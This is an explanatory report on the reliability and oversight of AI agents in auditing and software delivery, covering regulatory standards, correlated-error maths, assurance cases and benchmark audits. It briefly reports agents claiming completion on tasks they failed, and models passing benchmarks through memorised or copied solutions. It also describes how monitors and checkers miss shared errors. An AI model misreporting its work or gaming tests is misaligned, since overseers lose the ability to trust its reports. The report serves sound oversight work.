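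AS 1215, the documentation standard, is similarly difficult to apply to agents' work. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions from the documentation, and to determine who did the work and who reviewed it. When an agent has done the work, it is natural to record the person who ran it, along with the tool and its version. But if that person ran a hundred agents overnight, a reader can tell little from the name about what the person looked at.

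The firm's own duties come from QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on quality control. The PCAOB adopted it in 2024 and, in August 2025, postponed its effective date from 15 December 2025 to 15 December 2026. It covers the technology a firm uses on its audits. As adopted, it requires the firm to evaluate its quality control system every year and report the result to the PCAOB, with certifications by named individuals. A firm that deployed an agent without knowing how often it failed might have to report a deficiency, even if no audit had gone wrong.

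### International standards and other countries

Many countries base their rules on standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its ISQM 1 requires a firm to identify and respond to risks to audit quality, including risks from technology. ISA 220 (Revised) requires the engagement partner to be involved enough throughout the audit to judge whether its conclusions are appropriate. The standard's explanatory material warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

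The IAASB consulted more than 240 people in late 2025, who generally thought these standards were a strong basis for dealing with technology but wanted practical help applying them, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). In November 2026 the board published the first of four guides on AI tools. It explains what counts as an AI tool and how responsibilities are divided between the firm and each audit team. Like the FRC's guidance, it adds no requirements. The guide on how teams should use and oversee the tools is due in 2027, so partners may have to supervise agents on audits of the 2026 accounts without it.

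In August 2026, the IAASB also proposed revising ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence, and two related standards. Grant Thornton Malta reports that the proposals include a new definition of audit evidence for the digital environment and more emphasis on the purpose of each procedure. This emphasis could help when auditors use agents, because whether an agent's scan of contracts is good enough depends on whether the auditor wants to find risks or to support a figure. These are still proposals, so auditors have to follow the existing standards.

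EU law regulates statutory auditors but has no specific rules for AI agents in audits, and it leaves much of the detailed work to national regulators. In April 2026, Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse toezichthouder* (2026) reported that the Netherlands still lacked concrete guidelines on AI in audits.

India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), has issued guidance that explicitly covers agentic AI. Financial Express' *NFRA’s first tech guidance warns auditors of AI risks* reports that the NFRA wants checks to match the risk, with far more scrutiny for an agent that selects and tests samples than for a translation tool. The NFRA also tells firms not to rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without evaluating the tool themselves. This is firmer than the FRC's position that independent assurance can be valuable and that a firm may also do its own tests.

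### Whether the signatory can check the work

Human responsibility may mean little if the person who signs the opinion cannot check the work behind it. In KPMG's trial, agents gathered, analysed and documented data, then drafted conclusions. Staff periodically checked the work, challenged the conclusions, and stepped in when an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. But The Irish Times reported broader concerns about whether auditors can adequately oversee machines. A partner cannot read everything that a hundred agents have read or see inside the model, and may stop looking closely after many correct results. If nobody on the team could realistically have caught an error, holding the partner responsible establishes whom to punish but does not help the investors who relied on the accounts.

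Regulators mostly reply by restating the principle that auditors are accountable for their work. Mark Babington, who leads regulatory standards at the FRC, said the auditor remains accountable "whatever technology a firm uses". Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, said in City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief* that the FRC regulates the people responsible for algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. In India, the NFRA said that an auditor cannot use technology to "explain away an inappropriate conclusion", and that relying excessively on a machine's output may itself be a failure of due care.

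Partners have never repeated all of their trainees' work. They rely on training, the firm's methods and layers of review. Under the auditing standards and the FRC's guidance, confidence in an agent's work can similarly come from how the firm designed and tested the agent, from staff who know its weaknesses, and from review. Stronger testing can justify lighter review. If these measures together are not enough, the auditor lacks sufficient evidence and cannot properly give a clean opinion. In that case, the partner's inability to check the work is a reason not to use the agent for that task, and the firm has to deal with the problem before the audit begins.

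This answer is reasonable, but it depends on firms knowing how often their agents fail. The comparison with trainees also has limits. A reviewer can question a trainee about their work, and the trainee has a career to protect. An agent's misunderstanding could also affect every audit in which the firm uses it, rather than the few a trainee works on.

Accountability also depends on regulators finding bad work, and they may find it late. DataSnipper, which sells audit software and so has an interest in the subject, reported that an FRC official said inspections had not yet caught up with AI, partly because they run about a year behind. The British government has also dropped a bill that would have replaced the FRC with a regulator that had stronger powers, according to City AM. Accountability gives firms a good reason to find out whether their agents work, but it is not evidence that the agents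 work.

### Duties without an agreed test

Auditors have no agreed way to weigh evidence from a whole population against evidence from a sample. The FRC concedes that it may be impossible to compare the two quantitatively and leaves the matter to professional judgement.

If an auditor correctly tests 60 contracts chosen at random from 10,000 and finds no errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the contracts are wrong. An auditor can't calculate a similar figure just because an agent read all 10,000 and reported no errors. Suppose the agent caught 90% of errors in testing. If its misses were unrelated to each other, it would miss all of three errors only once in a thousand times. But if it is wrong about when the company earns the money from a yearly contract, it will miss the same error in all 10,000, even though an auditor who understood the timing would find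 it in the first contract.

A firm could have a person test a random sample of the contracts the agent passed, to estimate an upper limit on how much the agent missed. The firm would still have to decide how much of its other work the agent's reading could replace, and the FRC gives no formula for this.

Other duties also depend on judgement. The FRC does not state how many deficient outputs a firm may tolerate. Testers often have to assess a language model's output qualitatively, and the official DataSnipper cited said the FRC might issue guidance on doing so. ISA 220 does not specify how many of an agent's intermediate results someone must read for the partner to be sufficiently involved. The FRC suggests that a firm might recertify a tool after an update that materially changes its performance, but the firm may have to repeat much of its testing to find out whether the change is material.

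## Calculating and arguing reliability in a chain of agents

Neither the laws on software delivery nor the auditing standards state how often an agent may fail. A company or audit firm that wants to rely on a chain of agents has to estimate how often the whole chain fails and persuade someone else that the estimate is sound.

### Twenty steps and a checker

Suppose, using invented figures, that agents change the invoicing program in 20 steps, from reading the request to releasing the new version, and that each step is correct 99% of the time. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole change is correct is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Nearly one change in five would contain an error, even though each agent rarely makes one.

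The company could add a checking agent that catches 90% of the errors at each step. If somebody corrects every error it catches, and the agent never spoils correct work, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. The whole change is then correct about 98% of the time.

If 30% of the errors are common-cause errors, which the checker always misses, and it still catches 90% of the rest, it misses 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37% of all errors. The share of correct changes then drops from 98% to about 93%. A second checker that misses the same common-cause errors would raise it only to 94%, and adding more of them would leave it there. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a similar model, in which agents are right or wrong together with a fixed probability and otherwise err independently.

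A company could easily arrive at the 98% figure by mistake. Staff who test the checker by planting errors will plant the ones they can think of, and the checker may well catch 90% of those. But the chain's reliability depends on how many of the coding agent's own errors the checker catches, so the company should collect those errors and test the checker on them.

Dependence between errors is less harmful in a chain without a checker. If the 20 steps tend to fail in the same runs, fewer runs fail overall, and the chain succeeds more than 82% of the time. If each step is 99% reliable, the chain's reliability must be between 80% and 99%, however the errors are related. With less reliable steps, this range can be too wide to be useful. For four steps that are each 75% reliable, it is 0% to 75%.

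Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, narrow the range by measuring how often steps succeed in the same run, then calculating the lowest reliability that fits those measurements. On data from a four-step chain, ten such measurements guaranteed a reliability of only 25%, and four more raised this to 41%. The paper also proves that assuming a particular pattern of dependence can be worse than assuming none. If the pattern is wrong, more data makes the estimate look more precise without making it correct.

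### How often agents share errors

The 30% in the illustration is a guess. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for billing code, but there is good evidence that it is well above zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules. When both agents were copies of one small open model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Some tasks are hard for any model, but replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap significantly, so sharing a model was part of the cause. Choosing the replacement from a different vendor had no measurable further benefit. The study is a preprint by independent researchers, and the 90% may not carry over to larger models.

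*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. The models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from accounting for a contract, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that better models will also be more independent.

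Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are often correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21). By the same formula, a thousand such judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, one looked significantly better than the other only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

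Agents can also share an error because they read the same faulty document. If the sales department mistakenly asks the coding agents to treat the yearly plan like the monthly one, a checker that uses that request as its standard will approve the revenue error, whatever model it runs on. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers, two of whom had to approve an action. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time with identical models and 96.8% with different ones. With separate sources of evidence, the rate fell to 6.7%. The researchers programmed these failures into the simulation, so the percentages do not predict how real agents would behave. But the reasoning does not depend on these percentages, and *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that someone who sees only the reviewers'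 reports cannot tell independent confirmation from repeats of one source.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies this to software tests. An agent that misreads a specification can write code and tests that agree with each other and are both wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the misreading, for example from the first agent's code or explanations. At the maintenance company, the testing agent should therefore work from the signed contracts and the accounting rules. Whether this is enough when both agents run on the same model remains an open question.

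The FRC is fairly optimistic about such reviews. It suggests that a model can meaningfully review even its own output if a new prompt gives it different priorities. That is plausible for slips that vary from one attempt to the next, but much less so for a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time. The results of Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that an auditor should not count such a review as an independent check.

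### Errors that arise between steps

Multiplying the steps' error rates also assumes that a chain works if every step works. The FRC describes three "combination risks" that can make this assumption false.

Amplification means that an insignificant error grows as later components process it. For example, an agent might round the daily revenue on a £1,200 yearly contract from £3.29 to £3. If a later agent multiplies this by 92 days and 10,000 customers, revenue comes out about £265,000 too low.

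A chain of agents can distort information even if each component does its job properly. For example, a contract may let the customer cancel after six months if the company agrees. One agent summarizes this as "cancellable after six months with consent", and the next shortens it to "cancellable". Each summary is reasonable for its length, but the last agent may treat the whole payment as refundable.

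Interface risk is the risk that components fail to communicate as intended. For example, if one agent writes a contract's start date of 1 October as 01/10/2026 and the next agent reads it as 10 January, the company will record almost a full year's revenue by the end of December instead of three months' revenue.

The calculation for 20 steps leaves out interface errors, amplification and distortion. Interface errors are the easiest to add, because the company can measure the handoffs and count them as extra steps. With 19 handoffs that each work 99.9% of the time, the chain's calculated reliability falls from 82% to 80%. Amplification and distortion are harder to include because each step would pass its own test. To find them, the company has to run the whole chain on cases with known answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty messages between agents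 in which 21% of failures gave no immediate signal, so the company should not wait for an agent to raise an alarm.

The FRC recommends reviewing early enough to stop errors from multiplying, using a fixed format for what components pass to each other, and recording the goal and the main intermediate results. It also recommends removing unnecessary steps, which has a large effect in the illustration, where a chain of ten steps that are each 99% reliable succeeds about 90% of the time.

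### The audit risk model

Auditors have long used a similar multiplication. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines detection risk as the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss a material misstatement that exists. Combined with inherent risk and control risk, it gives the usual form of the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For example, an auditor who sets inherent risk at 1 assumes that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. If the company's controls would miss it half the time and the auditor's procedures would miss it 10% of the time, audit risk is 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

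Now suppose the company uses an AI agent to check entries in its ledger, and the auditor's agent runs on a similar model. The auditor's agent never catches 20% of the misstatements that pass the company's controls, and it still misses 10% of the rest. Detection risk becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28, and audit risk rises to 14%. Even if the auditor's agent caught all the rest, audit risk would still be 10%.

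To get back to 5%, the auditor would need a further procedure that finds about 64% of the misstatements the agent missed. The procedure would also have to suit the type of error. For example, asking customers to confirm what they owe would not reveal the revenue error in the yearly plan, because the invoices are correct.

The formula's definitions account for this problem. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, splits detection risk into two parts, one for analytical procedures and one for detailed tests. It defines each as the chance of missing a misstatement that has already passed the earlier checks. On that definition, the correct detection risk in the example is 28%. But an audit firm that tests its agent centrally, on misstatements of all kinds, will measure a risk closer to 10% and may use that figure in the formula. The standard's appendix makes this mistake easier to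 make by describing the risks as "independent", although it also warns that the model is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors".

In a footnote to an earlier version of the appendix, the PCAOB assumed that nonsampling risk was negligible, given the firm's quality controls. Nonsampling risk is the risk that an auditor looks at the right item and draws the wrong conclusion. When people tested samples, it was reasonable to focus the calculation on the items they had not looked at. If an agent reads every contract, nonsampling risk is the main thing the auditor has to estimate. An auditor should therefore find out which models the client uses in its own controls before deciding how much to rely on an agent.

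### How much testing can prove

If an agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. This is why a sample of 60 contracts with no errors supports an error rate below 5%, an example that also appears in AS 2315.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. If the maintenance company makes 20 billing changes a month, 30,000 changes would take 125 years, so it would have to rely on artificial tests or make a more modest claim, such as a failure rate below 1%, which 300 trials without a failure would support.

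The reliability the company can claim depends on what it counts as a trial. If it tests a single step 300 times, it can claim 99% for that step, but a chain of 20 such steps may succeed only about 82% of the time. It can claim 99% for the whole chain if each of the 300 trials runs the chain from start to finish.

An auditor's task is sometimes easier. A firm can show that an agent misses fewer than 10% of misstatements by testing it on about 30 cases that each contain one, provided the agent finds them all. But those misstatements have to resemble the ones that get past clients' controls.

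The rule requires the trials to be independent. Running 300 contracts through an agent a hundred times shows how much its answers vary but reveals little about contracts outside the set, so the runs do not count as 30,000 independent trials. Likewise, 10,000 contracts written from one template are close to a single trial of whether the agent interprets that template correctly. The trials must also represent the work the agent will do, and somebody must be able to recognise a failure. If a language model grades the trials and misinterprets a contract in the same way as the agent, it will mark the failure as a success.

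A changed workload can make a correct test result irrelevant. Suppose an agent passes 30,000 trials on monthly contracts, and the company then introduces the yearly plan. If yearly contracts make up 5% of the new workload and the agent gets every one wrong, it fails on 5% of all contracts, which is 500 times the rate that the tests seemed to rule out.

A model update weakens the claim in a different way, because the 30,000 trials were trials of the old model. The company may argue that the new model behaves the same, but it needs evidence for that too. Passing 3,000 fresh trials after the update would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, so the company would have to weaken its claim tenfold or keep testing. It could also rerun its old tests, which takes little effort and will expose some new faults. But if developers have spent months adjusting the agent until it passes those tests, passing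 them again is weaker evidence that it will do other work reliably.

The FRC's reasons for recertifying a tool include updates, a materially different use, observed performance problems, new standards or guidance, and the passing of time.

### An assurance case for the invoicing program

Testing alone can rarely support the claim a company wants to make, so the company has to combine test results with other evidence. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It contains a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into parts, evidence for each part, and the doubts that could defeat the claim.

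For the yearly plan, the claim might be that the agents' change will not leave reported revenue wrong by more than £50,000 at the end of any month. The company intends to offer the plan to 20 customers for the first month, then to everyone.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Only 20 customers can take the plan in the first month | The release settings, and a failed attempt to change them from the agents' accounts | A manager may raise the limit before the checks are finished |
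| Revenue from existing customers is unaffected | The old and new versions give identical revenue for every existing contract | A later refund or renewal may use code that this comparison did not reach |
| The program treats the new plan correctly | An accountant recalculates revenue for the 20 customers from their signed contracts | The 20 may not include a cancellation or a mid-year upgrade |
| The evidence still applies | Records of program and model versions, with all checks repeated after a change | The vendor may alter the model without notice |

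The first part is the strongest because it does not depend on how reliable the agents are. If the program recorded the full £1,200 too early for all 20 customers, the error would be at most £24,000. The evidence for this part comes from inspecting the settings and trying to break them. According to AS 2315, sampling generally does not suit controls that depend mainly on segregation of duties.

The third part is weaker than it looks because twenty correct contracts, treated as a random sample, are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. If 10,000 customers later took the plan and the program recorded £900 too much for 14% of them, revenue would be overstated by about £1.3 million. To keep the error below £50,000, no more than 55 of the 10,000 contracts could be wrong, and supporting that limit would require a random sample of about 550 contracts with no errors.

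However, the invoicing program is ordinary software. Once the agents have finished, it applies the same rule to every contract with the same terms, so one correct result is good evidence that it handles similar contracts correctly. The company could list the kinds of terms it offers, including cancellations and upgrades, and have the accountant calculate an example of each. This would be better evidence than checking 550 ordinary contracts, if the list is complete. This argument would fail if an agent read each contract and decided the revenue itself, because it might treat two identical contracts differently.

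The accountant should not see the agents' explanation first, for the same reason that a testing agent should not. Someone outside the project should also try to add doubts to the table. The people who write an assurance case usually want the release to go ahead, and a tidy argument can make weak evidence look convincing.

### Reliability profiles for financial firms

A bank with hundreds of agents would struggle to compare hundreds of separately written arguments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for the claim and its evidence. Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. The proposal aims to fill part of the gap left in April 2026, when US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk.

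A profile covers one agent as a firm has set it up, including the model version, tools and permissions. It records the claim that the agent works reliably within four limits: how much it does without human involvement, the setting in which it works, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. A profile also has minimum conditions, called floors, so a good average score cannot hide a critical failure.

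The amount of evidence depends on the profile's level. At Level 1 a firm compiles its own documents and settings, without running the agent. At Level 2 it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. If the evidence for the four limits reaches different levels, the whole profile gets the lowest. A separate label covers tests in a shared environment. These tests would let firms compare agents but would provide less evidence of how an agent behaves in their own systems.

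One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that may read code, run tests and open a pull request, but may not merge the change, release it or alter the pipeline. A person must approve each merge. The profile lasts one month, or until a material change to the model, tools or controls. It does not cover customer-facing systems, so the maintenance company would probably need a separate assessment before using the agent on its invoices.

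Reviewers must also check the proposals they approve. If the logs show that they accept everything almost at once, the agent must be classed in the profile as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Firms can test reviewers by inserting harmless but incorrect proposals and counting how many they catch.

One agent may be able to retrieve data, another to prepare a payment and a third to submit it, so the group can do something that none of its members can do alone. Hsu and colleagues sensibly propose testing the group as a whole and giving a separate profile to any platform on which a firm builds many agents. If the platform's profile fails, every profile that depends on it becomes void, because a fault in the platform is a common-cause error for all the agents on it.

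Hsu and colleagues' paper is a working draft that proposes this scheme but reports no trial of it, and they describe compiling profiles for real agents as the next step. They do not yet know whether two reviewers would classify the same agent in the same way, or which measures predict real incidents. They also have not settled who would qualify as an independent assessor, how many times to repeat a test, or how to combine evidence about components without overstating confidence in the whole. A firm could therefore fill in the form correctly and still lack the evidence for a claim as strong as 1 failure in 10,000.

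### Recurring readiness checks

A profile can expire because of a change that nobody at the firm made or noticed. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) addresses this problem for agents built by staff who are not engineers. It describes a large aerospace company where an agent in the legal department had begun to handle sensitive work, and nobody could answer when somebody asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly.

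One proposal is a readiness contract, a list of conditions that must hold before anyone relies on an agent. The conditions might include that the agent can reach its source documents, that its tools return the expected fields, that its output has the right structure, and that a named person is responsible for it. The company checks the list on a schedule and after any relevant change. If a condition fails, the owner receives a diagnosis and a suggested repair, and the company can restrict the agent's use until it is ready again.

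An auditor's contract-reading agent could have a condition that a £1,200 yearly contract starting on 1 October must produce £300 of revenue by 31 December. This would catch an update that broke the agent's handling of yearly contracts. It would not catch a mistake about a kind of contract that the list of conditions omits. Levy and Berger do not claim that an agent that passes is always correct.

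They built a prototype auditor from a customised version of ChatGPT and gave it six scenarios, such as a missing source document, a tool error and an agent with no owner. They wrote down the expected findings in advance, and the prototype matched all six. Where it lacked the evidence to decide, it reported that the answer was unknown. But the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and even if the six had been a random sample of real problems, six successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

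Levy and Berger did not measure what share of real problems the auditor finds, how often it raises a false alarm, or how quickly a company recovers after a warning. They acknowledge that the auditor is itself a language model, so an update could degrade it along with the agents it checks. Where a condition has a definite answer, such as the £300, an ordinary program can check the agent's result against it and avoid that risk.

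## Controlled tests of agents in software delivery and operations

Experimenters can count how often an agent makes mistakes by giving it tasks with known answers. For software, most published counts come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored automatically. Errors in the scoring therefore make the counts less accurate.

### What a passed test proves

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a real bug report or request that a developer later resolved. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the others check that the rest of the program still works.

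OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

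OpenAI audited these tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. If every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

Faults of this kind make agents look less capable than they are, but the audit also found a problem that makes them look more capable. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, which means the models had seen them in training. One model solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Results that depend on remembered answers don't show how an agent would handle the maintenance company's billing code, which has never been public.

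OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of the whole set, reports that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That is fairly consistent with the engineers' figure, which also includes tasks whose main fault was that the tests were too easy to pass (9.4% of the benchmark).

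If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of it. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Others may come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' change histories. Weak tests are worse than strict ones for a company deciding whether to rely on an agent, because they let incomplete changes through.

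Even good tests check only part of what a project needs. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects whether they would accept agents' changes. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so their decisions were rather noisy. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

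Maintainers rejected some changes for style, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Each agent had a single attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which made the study harder for the agents, but METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made it easier. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The result is therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do, but it is good evidence that a change can pass the tests without being fit to merge.

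Tests that agents write can prove even less. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged fixes that agents had written for slow software. When the researchers measured 30 of them, 18 delivered the intended improvement and 9 had no significant benefit or made things worse. For 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked. A reviewer can check for this by running the new tests on the old code.

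An agent's own report that it has finished is even weaker evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports 1,750 runs on 50 tasks, in which one model always submitted work but solved the task only 44% of the time.

### Diagnosing and repairing live systems

Site reliability engineering is the job of keeping live software running, as distinct from writing it. AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks from early 2025, gave agents a running system with a simulated failure. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object in *SREGym* that these benchmarks mostly put a single failure into an otherwise healthy system. AIOpsLab also scored detection, diagnosis and repair as separate problems, although in a real incident a wrong diagnosis usually leads to a wrong repair.

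SREGym tests agents on 90 problems, with faults ranging from wrong settings to damaged disks. Harmless disturbances occur at the same time. The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands. It submits a diagnosis, then a repair. In one problem, a monitoring component cannot start and a wrong network port is blocking customers' requests, so the agent has to recognise that the port matters more.

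Programmed checks establish whether the system has recovered, and a language model grades the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions. Agents correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the problems and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%, depending on the agent and the model it ran on. They did well on faults in the application and much worse on faults in the layers beneath it. When several things failed at once, they tended to find only part of the cause. The grader ran on the same model as some of the agents, which creates a risk of common-cause errors, but it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

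*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over a longer period. About 60 faults begin over an hour, followed by half an hour with no new ones. Each fault disappears after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has fixed it. The agent runs every two minutes with the alerts so far and its own notes, and nobody tells it when a fault begins. Some of the faults are code changes that pass their unit tests, much as the yearly plan's revenue error passed the tests on invoice totals.

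For each fault, an agent earns a third of the credit for linking the right alerts to an incident, a third for then identifying the service and component at fault, and a third for repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Failed repairs do not fully explain this score. Agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was active, but an agent that identified every fault, repaired none and broke no rules would have scored 67.

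The schedule is deliberately harsher than a normal hour, with about six faults active at once. The agent gets only about two chances to act on a fault that lasts four minutes. The test is good evidence that these agents cannot cope with many incidents at once, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle a single fault on its own.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks built around real open-source applications. Its scoring also checks that a repair is safe and keeps the system's overall performance stable. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time, and the failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that caused new damage. With only 20 tasks, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

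The best scores in these three benchmarks cannot be compared directly, because the tasks and scoring differ. But in each benchmark, the best agent left a substantial share of the faults unrepaired. On this evidence, an agent could help an engineer on call, but a company could not justify letting it work on a payment system unsupervised.

### One agent or several

A company might use several agents instead of one so that they can divide the work and check each other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such teams into 14 kinds. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), this taxonomy, called MAST, now organises 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks for building agent teams.

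The 14 kinds fall into three groups. Failures of system design include disobeying the task specification and having no condition for stopping. Failures between agents include ignoring another agent's report and carrying on without asking about an unclear instruction. Failures of verification include approving a wrong result. The share of failures in each group is less certain than the list, because a language model labelled the full set of records and the published percentages have changed between versions. *Maat* (2026) therefore leaves out how often each kind occurs.

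Cemri and colleagues studied teams of agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes additional failures that arise when agents have different owners and private information, such as never finding out that another agent has a needed capability. A company whose coding agents work with a supplier's agents could have this problem.

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all of these failures. That may be right, but a list of failed agent teams cannot show whether a single agent would have done better on the same work.

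Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested one agent against four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from three vendors and keeping the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same. In an independent team, the agents work separately and another component joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents also discuss the work directly with each other.

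The table gives average success rates for a single agent and two of the team designs. Some of the team figures are calculated from the percentage changes that the paper reports.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
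| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Financial analysis suits a team because the work is easy to divide. One agent can read the news about a merger while others read the company's filings and assess the effect on its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent. One agent working alone made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the object. A centralised team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent, and used much of its budget on messages.

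Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This finding was more robust in their statistical checks than their others, but it has exceptions. On office tasks, for example, a decentralised team scored 66% against the single agent's 63%. Because the budget was fixed, each agent in a team also had less computation to use, and a company willing to pay for more might get better results.

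The software results are the least certain because each combination of model and design was tested on only 20 tasks. The difference between 52% and 51% is too small to be meaningful, and even the drop to 44% needs to be confirmed on more tasks.

The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent teams, for example, failed 63% of the time on average, against 53% for a single agent. The researchers applied the same average amplification figure for each design to all six benchmarks, so these figures are weak evidence about software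 in particular.

The ranking of the designs is more informative than the size of the figures. Independent teams did poorly partly because the researchers defined them as having no step at which anyone could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. An orchestrator that checked the work reduced one common error, losing track of information from earlier steps, to 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. Adding direct discussion between agents to an orchestrator did not always help. Hybrid teams made more accumulated calculation errors than single agents did, and 12.4% of their errors were failures of coordination, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

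*From Spark to Fire* (2026) appears to contradict this, because in its experiments errors spread quickly through teams organised around a central agent and more slowly through decentralised ones. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the orchestrator's own accuracy. An orchestrator that checks the work can stop another agent's error, but its own errors reach every agent below it.

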